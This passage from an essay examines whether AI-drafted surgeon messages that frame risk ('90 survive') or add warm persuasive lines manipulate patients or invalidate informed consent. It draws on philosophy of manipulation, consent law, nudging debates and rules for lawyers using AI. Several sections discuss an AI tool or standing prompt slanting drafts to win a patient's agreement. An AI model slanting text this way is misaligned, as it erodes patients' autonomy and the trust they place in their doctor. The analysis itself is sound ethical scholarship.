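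Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing the actual message with the one the sender would have written if the aim had been to reveal reasons. A difference between them is a sign of manipulation. For the message with both figures, though, there would be no difference whatever the surgeon's motive, because a message meant to reveal reasons would contain the same sentence. The comparison is therefore better at detecting slanted text than an indifferent surgeon.

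### Doing without a single definition

Since every account has counterexamples, some writers combine several. In a proposal about AI language systems that Klenk describes, Kenton and colleagues count an influence as manipulation if it bypasses rationality, tricks the person or applies pressure. Such a list has the errors of each item on it. The items also call for different remedies, since a disclaimer might deal with hidden influence but would do nothing about pressure. And software could not easily apply the list to a text, because the same words, such as "You promised to give it to me!", may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

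According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen's 2025 book argues that people call an influence manipulation when it resembles operating a person like a machine. The book doesn't give necessary and sufficient conditions, but features that strengthen the resemblance include exploiting a vulnerability, lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target and departure from what one would expect in the situation. The warm message has several of these features. The patient may be anxious, she doesn't know where the warmth came from, and she wouldn't expect her surgeon to have used software to write the message. The survival figure alone has fewer, partly because patients expect doctors to quote such figures.

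The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has moved in a similar direction. Klenk quotes Sunstein's earlier definition, on which an action is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Klenk objects that many harmless influences make no attempt to engage anyone's reflection. In his 2025 book, Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the ordinary idea. He proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose if it picks out the forms that governments ought to regulate. He hasn't judged the surgeon's messages, but by his earlier definition the one with both figures is the least manipulative and the warm one is the most, because the warm one's last two sentences encourage the patient to trust instead of think.

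The table applies each account to the four messages, again on the assumption that the surgeon chose the wording only to get a yes.

| Account | Survival figure only | Both figures | Frightening detail | Warm tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bypassing reason, read loosely | Yes | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Inducing a mistake | If it makes her too hopeful | No | If her fear exceeds the danger | If she takes kindness as evidence |
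| Pressure | No | No | No | If refusing feels like a betrayal |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sunstein's earlier definition | Partly | No | Partly | Largely |
| Cohen's resemblance to operating a machine | Slightly | Hardly | Somewhat | More clearly |

On several of these accounts, the warm message is closer to manipulation than the survival figure is, although most discussion of framing is about figures. The accounts disagree most about the frightening message. Much of that disagreement depends on facts outside the message, such as how common the symptom is and why the surgeon mentioned it, so two surgeons could send the same words and only one of them be manipulating the patient.

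A hospital that wants to check its drafts has to do so while philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is. Barnhill suggests that in practice, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is objectionable. In the warm message, the feature is two sentences that give the patient no information about the operation.

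### When nobody meant to slant the draft

In a second version of the case, the surgeon asks the AI tool only for a message explaining the operation. The tool returns a draft with the survival figure alone and the two warm sentences at the end. The surgeon checks that the figure of 90 is correct, notices nothing else and sends the message. The patient agrees to the operation, but she would have asked for more time if the message had given both figures in a plainer tone. Has anyone manipulated her?

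One can argue that nobody has:

1. A message manipulates a person only if someone intends to influence her in a manipulative way, for example by tricking her.
2. The AI model has no intentions.
3. The surgeon intended only to explain the operation.
4. Nobody else intended to influence the patient in a manipulative way through the message.
5. So nobody manipulated the patient.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

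**Whether manipulation needs that intention.** In a review of a 2014 collection of essays, Harrison describes Marcia Baron's view that an intention to influence someone is enough if the person is reckless about how they do it. The intention need not be conscious. In the same collection, Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives lavish presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Joan seems to be manipulating them, though she doesn't consciously mean to. Defenders of the premise can reply that Joan isn't manipulating anyone, but they would then have to explain why people so readily describe young children as manipulative.

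Baron's view still requires that the surgeon wants something from the patient. A surgeon who has recommended an operation usually wants the patient to agree, so the question is whether the surgeon was reckless, which ordinarily means ignoring a known risk. A surgeon who has seen the tool favor survival figures before, and approves the draft without checking for it, is reckless and on Baron's view has manipulated the patient. A surgeon who has never heard of the problem is at most negligent, which Baron's view doesn't count as manipulation. That surgeon's mistake is easy to make, since the physicians whom McNeil and colleagues tested were as susceptible to the wording as patients.

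**Whether the model needs intentions.** Klenk accepts that AI systems may have no intentions but argues that they can have functions. A video site's recommendations have the function of keeping people watching, whatever any particular engineer intended. If a vendor tuned a drafting tool to raise the share of patients who accept surgery, its drafts would have the function of getting patients to agree. A tool that the vendor built to explain treatments has no such function, and Klenk does not count purely accidental influence as manipulation. He also sees a risk that his view is too broad. If language models produce text without any concern for truth or reasons, everything they write might count as manipulative, and the word would no longer separate good uses from bad ones.

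Others hold that manipulation proper requires intention, and allow that machines manipulate in a looser sense or exert "manipulation-like" influence. The choice of term matters little to the patient, but it matters more when a law prohibits manipulation, because a court may have to decide whether the word covers a tool without intentions.

The aim may have belonged to someone other than the surgeon, who may not have written all of the instructions. If whoever wrote the hospital's standing prompt told the model to encourage patients to accept recommended treatment, that person had the aim, even if the surgeon never saw the prompt. People can manipulate others through honest intermediaries. The philosopher Joel Rudinow imagined a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer reports this in good faith, and the hospital's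 rules then force a psychiatrist to admit the man, although she sees through him. Like the officer, the surgeon who signs the message is carrying out someone else's plan.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a weaker version of this reply, in which it is enough that a system's designer took too little care to prevent manipulative behavior. But careful people also get results they didn't plan, as Emory's team did when it changed models. So for some drafts, nobody will have had the aim.

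Allen Wood defines manipulation by what happens to the victim's freedom and reason, so on his view it can occur without a manipulator. Harrison finds some sense in this, since a tree that falls on you restricts your movement as much as a person who pins you down. But he sides more with Baron, who points out that people speak of "force" and not "coercion" when nobody is coercing anyone. A barking dog can make you cross the road, but it doesn't insult your dignity as a person's threat would.

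The patient's situation is somewhere between the dog and the threat. Nobody schemed against her, but the message came from a person who owed her care. Klenk separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and his definition covers only the first. It is therefore compatible with saying that the patient was manipulated although nobody acted manipulatively. That sounds odd, but it describes her position fairly well.

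If there was no slanted instruction and the surgeon had no warning about the tool, "manipulation" seems too strong a word. The surgeon gave the patient a slanted account by accident, though the patient can still complain about it. Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right. If the patient has a right to a balanced account from her surgeon, the slanted account infringed that right, whether or not anyone meant to withhold a balanced one.

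### Who is to blame

Whether someone manipulated the patient and who deserves blame are separate questions. A four-year-old can manipulate a parent and deserve very little blame. A surgeon who approves an important letter after looking at it for ten seconds may deserve a good deal of blame, even if they have manipulated nobody.

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that the technology redistributes responsibility and sometimes obscures it, but doesn't remove it. Because the output reads like the work of a thoughtful colleague, people defer to it and check less. With a slanted draft, the surgeon may assume that the vendor tested the tool, while the vendor assumes that surgeons read what they sign. It is reasonable to divide the blame by what each of them could have known and changed. Whoever wrote a standing prompt is responsible for its instructions, and a vendor is responsible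 for any tendency it knew about but didn't disclose. The surgeon is responsible for what a careful reading would have revealed, because the patient is relying on the surgeon and has probably never heard of the vendor.

The surgeon may also find the arrangement unfair. Klenk discusses an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that people who write with AI can still be blamed when things go wrong but earn less praise when things go well. On this view, the surgeon deserves less of a patient's gratitude for a kind letter that software mostly wrote, but is still open to blame if the letter misleads her.

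Blaming someone for an intention also requires evidence of it. Moore, in Philosophy in Review (2016), notes that this is difficult for accounts like Noggle's, since other people can only guess at what someone intended. AI drafting may make intentions easier to establish. A handwritten letter doesn't record why the surgeon wrote "90 survive", but a typed request asking the AI to "help her say yes" is fairly plain evidence, if the hospital keeps it. Such a record would also help a surgeon who had asked only for an explanation.

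### Why manipulation is wrong, and whether a good result excuses it

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two grounds for thinking manipulation wrong. The first, which comes from Kant's ethics, is autonomy. Manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. Claudia Mills similarly writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. The second ground is welfare. Manipulation replaces the choice of the person whose life is at stake with that of an outsider, who usually knows less about that life.

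The argument from welfare still applies in medicine, even though the surgeon knows far more than the patient about the operation. The surgeon can tell the patient the odds, but the patient knows better how she would bear months of recovery, and whether she would rather face a one in ten chance of dying soon or a slow decline at home.

Greenspan describes another approach, in which manipulation is a violation of trust. This approach best explains what is wrong with the warm message. The message gives the patient both figures and leaves her free to refuse, but it uses the relationship she depends on for honest advice to get a particular answer from her.

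Some people deny that manipulation is wrong in itself. Sarah Buss argues that it leaves a person able to choose, since the manipulator relies on her choosing, and that it is common and often harmless, as in courtship. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because so much of it eases awkwardness and insecurity. A surgeon who jokes with a frightened patient before explaining the risks influences her by something other than reasons, and probably helps her think. These examples are persuasive, but they count as manipulation only if the word is used broadly, and they don't show that it would be harmless to joke in order to stop her asking about the risks.

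Hardly any philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. Most people would want an interrogator to trick a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. There are two main ways to allow for such cases. Manipulation may be pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but can be outweighed. Or it may be only prima facie wrong, meaning that there is a presumption against it, which some situations cancel altogether, as when a footballer feints to the left. Noggle holds that manipulation is always presumptively immoral, because mistakes are bad, but that extreme situations can justify it. Susser and colleagues also allow that a greater benefit may justify the harm.

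Barnhill's example of a nurse who flirts with a patient to get him to take his medicine is closer to the surgeon's case. Many people would forgive the nurse if the medicine was very important and nothing else had worked. But if manipulation always counts against an action, it matters whether an honest method was available, and a surgeon writing a message nearly always has one. The surgeon can give both figures, recommend the operation openly, explain why and offer to talk.

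A surgeon who uses a good outcome as an excuse also has to predict that outcome. About 10 of every 100 patients who agree to this operation will die, including some who would have refused it if they had read a different message.

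## Does a chosen frame spoil informed consent?

Suppose the patient reads "90 survive" and agrees to the operation. Cutting into someone's body is normally a serious wrong, but her consent makes it permissible. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* calls consent valid if it successfully waives a right, which here is her right not to be cut into. If the surgeon's choice of words made her consent invalid, she still has that right, and the surgeon wrongs her by operating even if the operation saves her life.

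### What valid consent requires

Ethicists usually give four conditions for valid consent:

- capacity: the patient is able to understand and weigh the decision
- disclosure: the doctor has told her the facts that matter
- understanding: she has grasped those facts
- voluntariness: nobody else is controlling her decision

A frame doesn't reduce the patient's capacity to decide, so anyone who thinks it spoils her consent has to show that it interferes with disclosure, understanding or voluntariness.

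The best-known account of voluntariness comes from Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in the same 1986 book as the example of the physician upset by a refusal. They hold that people act autonomously when they act intentionally, with understanding and without controlling influences. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, and they require only a substantial amount of each. On their account, coercion is always controlling, rational persuasion never is, and manipulation can fall anywhere between, depending on how hard it is to resist.

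"90 survive" is difficult to place on that scale. The frame looks easy to resist because the patient could work out the number of deaths in a second, but most readers don't think to do so. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people still felt inclined to choose differently under each wording after they had seen both.

Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish a patient who has autonomously authorized an operation from one whose paperwork satisfies the hospital's rules. A signed form shows that the rules were met, but it is only evidence that the patient autonomously authorized the operation.

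### What the law makes doctors disclose

Jerry Canterbury had back surgery at 19. His surgeon had not told him that the operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. After the operation and a fall from his hospital bed, Canterbury lost the use of his lower body, and he never fully recovered. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant in deciding about the treatment. Lawyers call such a risk "material". Earlier courts had mostly asked what doctors customarily disclosed, and courts in many American states still do.

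The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and diabetic mothers had a 9% to 10% chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this, because serious harm to the baby was unlikely and she believed women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court ruled that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. It added that doctors have to explain reasonable alternatives and make the information comprehensible, and that bombarding patients with technical detail doesn't do this.

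The obstetrician reasoned much like the surgeon who wants to "help her say yes". She left out a fact for her patients' own good because she expected it to change their answers, but under the court's test that expectation was a reason to mention it.

Ten deaths in 100 is clearly a material risk. A surgeon who writes only "90 survive" can argue that the message discloses it, since anyone can subtract 90 from 100, and neither case was about how a doctor worded a risk they had mentioned. A patient who sues must usually also show that proper disclosure would have led to a different decision, and it would be hard to prove that reading "10 die" instead of "90 survive" would have done that. The surgeon is at greater legal risk if the message leaves out the other treatments, or what is likely to happen without the operation, because the patient can't work these out from the survival figure.

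### The argument that a frame invalidates consent

A critic of the surgeon could argue as follows:

1. The surgeon wrote "90 survive" to win the patient's agreement, and she agreed. She would have refused if she had read "10 die".
2. The two sentences give her the same information about the operation.
3. So her agreement depended on wording that gave her no reason to agree.
4. Agreement that depends on such wording is not an autonomous choice.
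5. Consent to an operation is valid only if it is an autonomous choice.
6. So her consent is invalid.

The first premise mentions the surgeon's motive, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. If the surgeon had written "90 survive" without considering the framing, the patient's agreement would have depended on the wording just as much. The same reasoning would undermine the refusal of a patient who reads "10 die" but would have agreed had she read "90 survive."

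In *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects*, Hanna (2011) considers a patient who consents to an operation under one description but would refuse it under another that is just as informative. Her consent suggests that she has waived her right, but her disposition to refuse suggests that she hasn't. Hanna draws the radical conclusion that her consent is irrelevant to whether the surgeon may proceed. He thinks that if being susceptible to framing undermines consent, there may be good reason to reconsider whether consent waives rights at all.

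The first premise is true of some patients, but nobody can tell which. Chwang points out in *Consent's Been Framed* that it is easy to see whether a person has consented but difficult to know whether she would have consented in other circumstances. A surgeon with 100 signed forms could suspect that some patients signed only because of the wording, but could not tell which ones.

### Whether the two sentences inform her equally

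Yeo rejects the second premise, since a patient who hears "10 die" as "at least 10 die" has misunderstood the risk.

The size of her error depends on how likely she thinks the numbers above the stated one are. If she takes "at least 10 die" to mean that every number of deaths from 10 to 100 is equally likely, she will expect 55 deaths on average. If she reads "90 survive" the same way, with a range of 90 to 100 survivors, she will expect 95 survivors and 5 deaths. These are extreme readings, and Yeo also considers milder ones, in which numbers far from the stated figure seem much less likely. But the smaller figure generally allows a larger error. So "90 survive" may mislead the patient less than "10 die" would, although it misleads her in the direction the surgeon wants.

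Yeo concludes that giving a one-sided figure is presumptively wrong even when nobody has lied, because doctors have a duty to disclose medically relevant facts and patients reasonably expect precise survival rates. It is justified only if the frame is needed to prevent great harm or greatly enhance the patient's autonomy, it is reasonably likely to work, and no honest method would work as well. A surgeon will rarely meet the last condition, because arguing openly for the operation may be just as effective.

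Director (2023) argues in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* that frames can't deceive because they are, by definition, logically equivalent ways of stating the same information. Yeo replies that this definition doesn't remove the effect on the reader, and that someone still has to decide whether a doctor may give one number and leave out the other. Yeo is right about that, but the evidence that readers take a stated number to mean "at least" that number is disputed. It justifies a precaution that adds a few words more easily than it justifies calling past patients' consent invalid.

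### Whether a trivial influence matters

Director mainly attacks the fourth premise. He argues that people often consent because of trivial things and that their consent still counts. For example, they agree more readily to see friends when they are in a good mood. A furniture seller makes a valid sale even if he says that 90% of his couches last more than five years, knowing that this sells better than saying that 10% don't. Director also imagines a waiter who refuses to bring a customer the salad special because she would have chosen the steak special if he had mentioned that instead. The refusal would be absurd, but this example is weaker than the one about the couch because hearing about the steak tells the customer something new about the menu.

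Director considers a narrower principle, that consent is invalid if it depends on something that should not be relevant. He finds this more plausible but still rejects it, because competent adults have a right to be inconsistent without interference.

However, a surgeon who doubts the patient's consent can send her both figures and ask again, which leaves the decision with her. According to Director, Hanna thinks that doubts about consent should lead doctors to use frames to steer patients towards the medically better option. Director's worry about paternalism is therefore a stronger objection to Hanna than to someone who only wants to send a second, better message.

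*Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent* also replies to Hanna, arguing that consent is not invalid merely because the person is prone to choose differently under an equivalent frame. That seems right. If consent were invalid whenever another accurate wording would have led the patient to refuse, surgeons could hardly ever be sure that they had valid consent.

### Why medicine may be stricter than a shop

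Chwang defends the critic's argument for medicine but not for ordinary purchases. A person who buys a bicycle consents validly even if the seller never mentioned the risk of severe injury, and even if knowing the risk would have changed the buyer's mind. A patient who agrees to surgery in similar ignorance may not have consented validly. Chwang suggests that the two cases differ because medical decisions usually have higher stakes, and because a layperson can compare cycling with taking the bus much more easily than surgery with watchful waiting.

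He thinks both reasons apply to framing. If it is important for patients to decide autonomously when a lot is at stake, it is important for them to reason consistently as well as to know the facts. Few surgeons are experts on framing, but someone on the medical team could be, just as someone has to be able to explain an MRI scan that a technician carries out. So if ignorance can invalidate a patient's consent, a framing effect can too.

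Director replies that consent works the same way in medicine and business, and that only the duties differ. A doctor, unlike a car dealer, has to act for the patient's good. A malicious doctor who framed a choice against a patient's interests would therefore wrong her, but her consent would still be valid. Director adds that buying a house is also a high-stakes decision, and that estate agents know more than buyers and frame loan rates to suit themselves.

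But a house buyer knows the agent wants a sale, and can hire a surveyor. The surgeon's patient thinks the person giving her the number is on her side, so she has less reason to check it.

Chwang's comparison with ignorance is also limited, because a patient who has read "90 survive" can work out how many die, but she can't discover a risk she has never heard of by thinking harder. The frame is a milder defect than ignorance, and it seems too strong to say that one slanted figure means she didn't consent to the operation. The surgeon may still have wronged her, because doctors should write fairly even when consent is valid. If the message also concealed the alternatives, her consent would be in doubt for the ordinary reason that nobody had told her about them.

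### Removing the effect

Chwang proposes eliminating the framing effect, so that the patient would give the same answer whichever wording she read. He imagines doing this with a hat that makes its wearer perfectly rational. In practice, a doctor could explain that 90% survival is the same as 10% mortality and that people tend to respond differently to the two. Chwang cites one study in which telling people to "think like a scientist" reduced framing effects. In another, the effect on medical decisions disappeared when people filled in a questionnaire listing the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment.

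Director doubts that such methods work, and quotes the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who sees little evidence that teaching people about their biases removes them. Gelfand, in *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge*, is more hopeful but says he knows of no study that has tested a warning of this kind. It might do nothing, or it might push patients too far the other way. He cites an experiment on attitudes to risk in which people sometimes overcorrected after learning that something had influenced them.

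A mixed frame is simpler, and Faden and Beauchamp recommended giving patients all the relevant frames. Chwang objects that this may not reveal what a patient really wants. She may be a natural pessimist, but the word "survival" may make her too hopeful wherever it appears, or she may hold on to whichever figure comes first. A pie chart wouldn't solve the problem either, because someone has to choose the colors, and red may attract more attention than blue.

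These effects are possible, but Chwang gives little evidence that they are common. Yeo proposes presuming that a frame doesn't spoil consent until someone shows that it does. Chwang points out that doctors can't cure all of a patient's ignorance and need only explain what is most important, and he applies the same standard to framing effects. By that standard, stating the figure as "90 survive and 10 die" is a good remedy.

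### Nudging patients for their own good

Some bioethicists think that doctors should use these effects instead of trying to remove them. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts choices without removing any option, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. In *Nudging and Informed Consent* (2013), Shlomo Cohen argued that nudges could resolve an old conflict in medicine between respecting a patient's freedom and protecting her from the harm a bad decision may cause, because a nudged patient can still choose any option but is more likely to choose well. Cohen conceded that some nudges improperly exploit weaknesses in how people think.

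Part of Cohen's case rests on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that informed consent exists to protect patients from coercion and deception. An accurate survival figure involves neither. Chwang answers that this argument assumes what Cohen needs to prove, that nothing else can invalidate consent. Someone who takes advantage of a drunk person's agreeable mood may neither threaten nor deceive them, but the drunk person's consent is invalid.

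Cohen's most developed example concerns how much to tell a patient. Within the range of reasonable amounts, he thinks a doctor may choose the longer version, expecting the patient to lose patience, accept the first option that is good enough and decline to hear the rest. Settling for a good enough option can be rational when finding out more takes effort, but this doctor is creating the effort to stop her from reaching the other options. An AI tool would let the doctor do this with almost no work, because it can write six pages about the first treatment as easily as one.

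Simkulet, in *Nudging, informed consent and bullshit*, thinks that nudging is incompatible with informed consent. He relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. A truth-teller and a liar both want the listener to believe what they say. A bullshitter cares only about the effect, like a pupil who hasn't read *Of Mice and Men* and talks about the strong and the weak to get a passing grade. Simkulet argues that a doctor who nudges is doing the same thing:

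1. Informed consent requires adequate disclosure, and adequate disclosure requires telling the truth.
2. A person tells the truth only if they intend the listener to believe what they say.
3. A doctor who nudges intends the patient to choose an option, whether or not she believes what the doctor says.
4. So a doctor who nudges hasn't told the truth, even if every sentence is accurate, and can't reasonably conclude that the patient has given informed consent.

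The request to "help her say yes" fits this description as well as it fits Klenk's account of manipulation as indifference. Simkulet also argues that a hospital can't easily tell a doctor who nudges for the patient's sake from one who nudges for a kickback, because a competent doctor's results may look much the same either way.

Most of the replies attack the third premise. Cohen, in *Truthful nudging* (2018), admits that zealous nudging can turn into bullshit but denies that all nudging is bullshit. In *Truth be told*, Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel describe a physician who explains accurately why a vaccine matters and also mentions that most people the patient's age get it. This physician wants the patient both to understand and to agree. Simkulet doubts that anyone can pursue both aims properly, and compares the attempt to explaining cataract surgery while juggling chainsaws. The comparison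 is not very convincing, because adding a persuasive fact needn't distract a doctor from explaining the others.

Gelfand adds that bullshitters misrepresent what they are doing, whereas patients know, or should know, that doctors try to guide them towards good treatments. He also rejects the first premise, using the case of a doctor whose patient isn't taking his cancer seriously. She exaggerates how bad chemotherapy will be and how little time it will give him. Once he is paying attention, she admits this and gives him the true figures, and he chooses chemotherapy. His consent seems valid despite the lie, but it is valid because she corrected the lie before he decided. A surgeon who sends a slanted message and waits for the signature makes no such correction.

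Simkulet's charge is fair against a surgeon who doesn't care whether the patient understands. It works less well as a test of the patient's consent, because a surgeon with the wrong aim may still send a message that informs the patient well.

*A Republican Argument Against Nudging and Informed Consent* (2018) draws another objection to nudging from the political theory that people are unfree when someone has arbitrary power to interfere with them. On this view, doctors who may nudge have that power over their patients, even if they use it kindly. *Habits, Nudges, and Consent* (2013) accepts that "soft" nudges can be compatible with informed consent but finds "hard" nudges, which work below the level of awareness and are more effective, more difficult to defend.

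In *Doctors, Patients, and Nudging in the Clinical Context*, Ploug and Holm distinguish three positions on how nudging relates to protecting autonomy through informed consent, and argue that none of them protects patients well enough in the clinic. They propose a fourth, that nudging and informed consent are valuable in different kinds of interaction. Simkulet's examples suggest how such a division might look. He does not object to dentists giving out toothbrushes, scheduling check-ups months ahead and sending reminders, none of which involves asking patients to authorize an operation.

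### If some frame is unavoidable

The most common defense of the surgeon is that any wording will influence the patient. Brooks (2013), in *Should we nudge informed consent?*, concludes that doctors should ask how best to nudge, not whether to. Director argues that if both available frames manipulate the patient, avoiding manipulation can't be a reason to choose either one, so the surgeon should use the frame that steers the patient towards her own good.

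An example from Noggle counts against this sort of reasoning. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He uses one of the bumps to push a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the push.

Director answers that if Jones has to bump into someone, he should do it harmlessly or helpfully. In his view, the example shows only that doctors mustn't nudge patients into harm. But suppose Jones knows the rival would hate the job, and pushes him off the train for his own good. The rival could still complain that the decision wasn't Jones's to make. So the harm was only part of what was wrong with the original push.

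The surgeon's situation also differs from Jones's on the crowded train. Director's argument requires a choice between two equally manipulative sentences, but the surgeon can use a third that gives both figures. Director rejects this mixed frame because one figure has to come first. But even if the order has some effect, a weaker influence is better than a stronger one, just as Jones should bump people as gently as he can.

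The defense is more persuasive about emphasis, since the surgeon can't avoid choosing an opening paragraph. But the surgeon can choose the one that best helps the patient decide, which may not be the one most likely to get a "yes". Director defends steering a patient only towards what she wants, which is a more careful position than the slogan that framing is inevitable. The doctor may have to talk to her to find out what she wants. But a surgeon who already knows can simply write, "You told me that you want to be at your daughter's wedding, and I think this operation gives you the best chance."

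Nudging is riskier when doctors don't know what a patient wants. Gelfand imagines a surgeon who wears scrubs to every consent discussion because they may make patients more likely to choose surgery, though nobody has confirmed this effect. Surgery may be right for most of these patients, but the scrubs would also sway the few who would have decided against it after thinking it over. A hospital's standing instruction to encourage recommended treatments would have the same problem on a larger scale.

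### Recommending openly

The surgeon can try to change the patient's mind without steering her through the wording. "I recommend the operation" may move her more than "90 survive" does, but it gives her a reason, because it tells her that an expert who knows her case thinks the operation is her best option. She can ask why, decide how much weight to give the surgeon's opinion, or get a second one, but she can't do any of this with a frame she doesn't notice.

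Simkulet goes further and argues that doctors sometimes have to recommend a treatment to inform the patient. If a patient with rabies hesitates over the vaccine, she probably hasn't understood that she will die without it, and a doctor who claimed to have no view would mislead her. Simkulet applies the same reasoning to some frames. The calmest message isn't always the best, because comforting language that left the rabies patient unworried would keep her from understanding her situation, while a frame that conveyed the right degree of alarm would help her understand it.

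Recommendations can also mislead. Simkulet notes that a patient may mistake a doctor's slight preference for a strong endorsement, so the surgeon should say how strong the preference is and give the reasons for it. A fair version of the message might read: "I recommend the operation, because without it I expect your breathing to get worse over the next two years. Of every 100 people who have it, 90 survive and 10 die. Some people in your position decide against it because of that risk." Here the surgeon tries to persuade the patient but also gives her the information she needs to disagree.

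### What doctors and medical students think

Soled, Cummings and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Care Physicians’ Perspectives on Nudging in Communication*, interviewed 54 intensive-care doctors at three Boston hospitals. Most saw nudging as a natural and necessary part of talking to patients and families, but most also had ethical concerns about it. One said, "I think it's unethical not to do it." Another found it "a little manipulative" and thought that a doctor with a view about the right treatment should state it. Forty-five of the doctors had no formal training in the subject.

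The doctors disagreed about how to nudge when the stakes were high. Some nudged less when a decision would affect a family for the rest of their lives, while others became more explicit and told the family what they would do. Many thought nudging was less appropriate when there was no clearly better option. Doctors with less experience tended to worry about autonomy, whereas those with more than 20 years' experience were more likely to regard nudging as inevitable and often helpful. Several distrusted statistics as a way to nudge because figures for a population may not apply to the individual patient, but others used lines such as "This procedure has an 85% success rate", which is almost the same as the surgeon's frame.

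Soled and colleagues used the interviews to list conditions that make a nudge more justified, including a trusting relationship, a patient who can easily resist and a patient who endorses the outcome. A nudge is also more justified if a bad decision would do more harm and if the stakes are lower, but these two conditions conflict in the surgeon's case. The operation kills one patient in ten and the disease may be worse, so the harm from a bad decision favors a nudge while the high stakes count against it.

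Intensive-care doctors often speak to the relatives of an unconscious patient under severe time pressure, so their views may not apply to a message that a patient reads at home. Patients may also see nudges differently from doctors. Soled and colleagues cite a study in which physicians preferred a nudge towards hospice care to one towards chemotherapy for a critically ill cancer patient, while people outside medicine preferred the reverse. Director cites interviews with 21 consumers who generally welcomed nudges towards healthy behavior from people they trusted, though some said they wouldn't like to learn later that someone had led them to a decision without their noticing. Director accepts that doctors should disclose their use of frames if better evidence shows that patients would otherwise lose trust.

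In *Medical Students’ Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Persuasion of Patients by Physicians*, Muckler, Thomas and colleagues (2025) asked about open persuasion, which they defined as using reasoning to change a patient's mind after the doctor has informed the patient and made a recommendation. Of the 237 University of Iowa medical students who answered, nearly all thought doctors should inform patients (97.5%) and make recommendations (95.8%), but only 55.7% thought doctors should try to persuade a patient who declines. Support rose with the danger, from about 48% for persuading a patient at high risk of a heart attack to take a statin to 64.1% for persuading a patient who was having a heart attack to stay in the hospital.

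Many of these students hesitated to endorse even reasoned argument once a patient had said no, yet 44.7% had seen a physician try to influence a patient's decision without making that clear to the patient. The survey covered one medical school, whose ethics course teaches that persuasion is sometimes justified, and fewer than half of its students replied. More than a third of those who replied had just finished their first year and had not yet begun clinical training.

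## Lawyers and financial advisers: duties, fees and wording

A lawyer needs the client's authority to accept a settlement offer, just as a surgeon needs the patient's consent to operate. Once the client agrees, courts usually enforce the settlement even if the lawyer advised badly, because the other side has relied on it. A client swayed by a slanted letter generally has to claim compensation from the lawyer instead. A pension adviser's client who buys an annuity normally cannot reverse the purchase after a short cancellation period.

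Whether a frame invalidates the client's agreement therefore matters less here than in surgery. It is more useful to ask what the professional owed the client beforehand, and both professions have written rules about that.

### What a lawyer owes a client with an offer to consider

Most American states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.0 defines informed consent much as medicine does, as agreement to a course of conduct after the lawyer has adequately explained its material risks and the reasonably available alternatives. But the rules mostly use the term for special permissions, such as letting a lawyer act despite a conflict of interest. Other rules matter more in an ordinary settlement. Under Rule 1.2, the client sets the objectives of the case and decides whether to settle. Under Rule 1.4, the lawyer must explain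 matters well enough for the client to make informed decisions. Under the official comments, the lawyer may not withhold information for the lawyer's own interest or convenience.

Rule 2.1 requires independent judgment and candid advice. Its first comment comes close to discussing framing. The client is entitled to the lawyer's honest assessment, but because legal advice often contains bad news, the lawyer may try to keep up the client's morale and put the advice in "as acceptable a form as honesty permits". The comment is about making bad news bearable. A lawyer could cite it in defense of writing "40,000 for certain" instead of "60,000 less than you claimed", but it does not support choosing the gentler wording because it makes the client more likely to sign.

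In July 2024 the association's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in *Formal Opinion 512*. A lawyer may use AI output as the starting point for advice but may not leave the advice to the tool. The lawyer must check the output, and how much checking it needs depends on the tool and the task. The committee warns mostly about errors in the output, such as invented citations, rather than accurate sentences that favor one answer.

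The opinion doesn't require lawyers to disclose every use of AI. They must disclose their use of it if the client asks, and they should consult the client when the output will influence a significant decision in the case. The committee's example is a lawyer who relies on AI to evaluate the likely outcome of litigation. If the AI tool had produced the 50% estimate in the settlement letter, the lawyer would clearly have to discuss that with the client. If the lawyer estimated the odds and the tool only worded the letter, the duty is less clear, but experiments on settlement suggest that the wording can influence the decision a good deal.

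### Experiments on settlement offers

In *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement*, Korobkin and Guthrie (1994) reported nine experiments, with nearly 450 people, that tested three possible psychological reasons why disputes fail to settle. These were framing, the wish for fair treatment, and reactive devaluation, which is the tendency to think less of an offer because an opponent made it.

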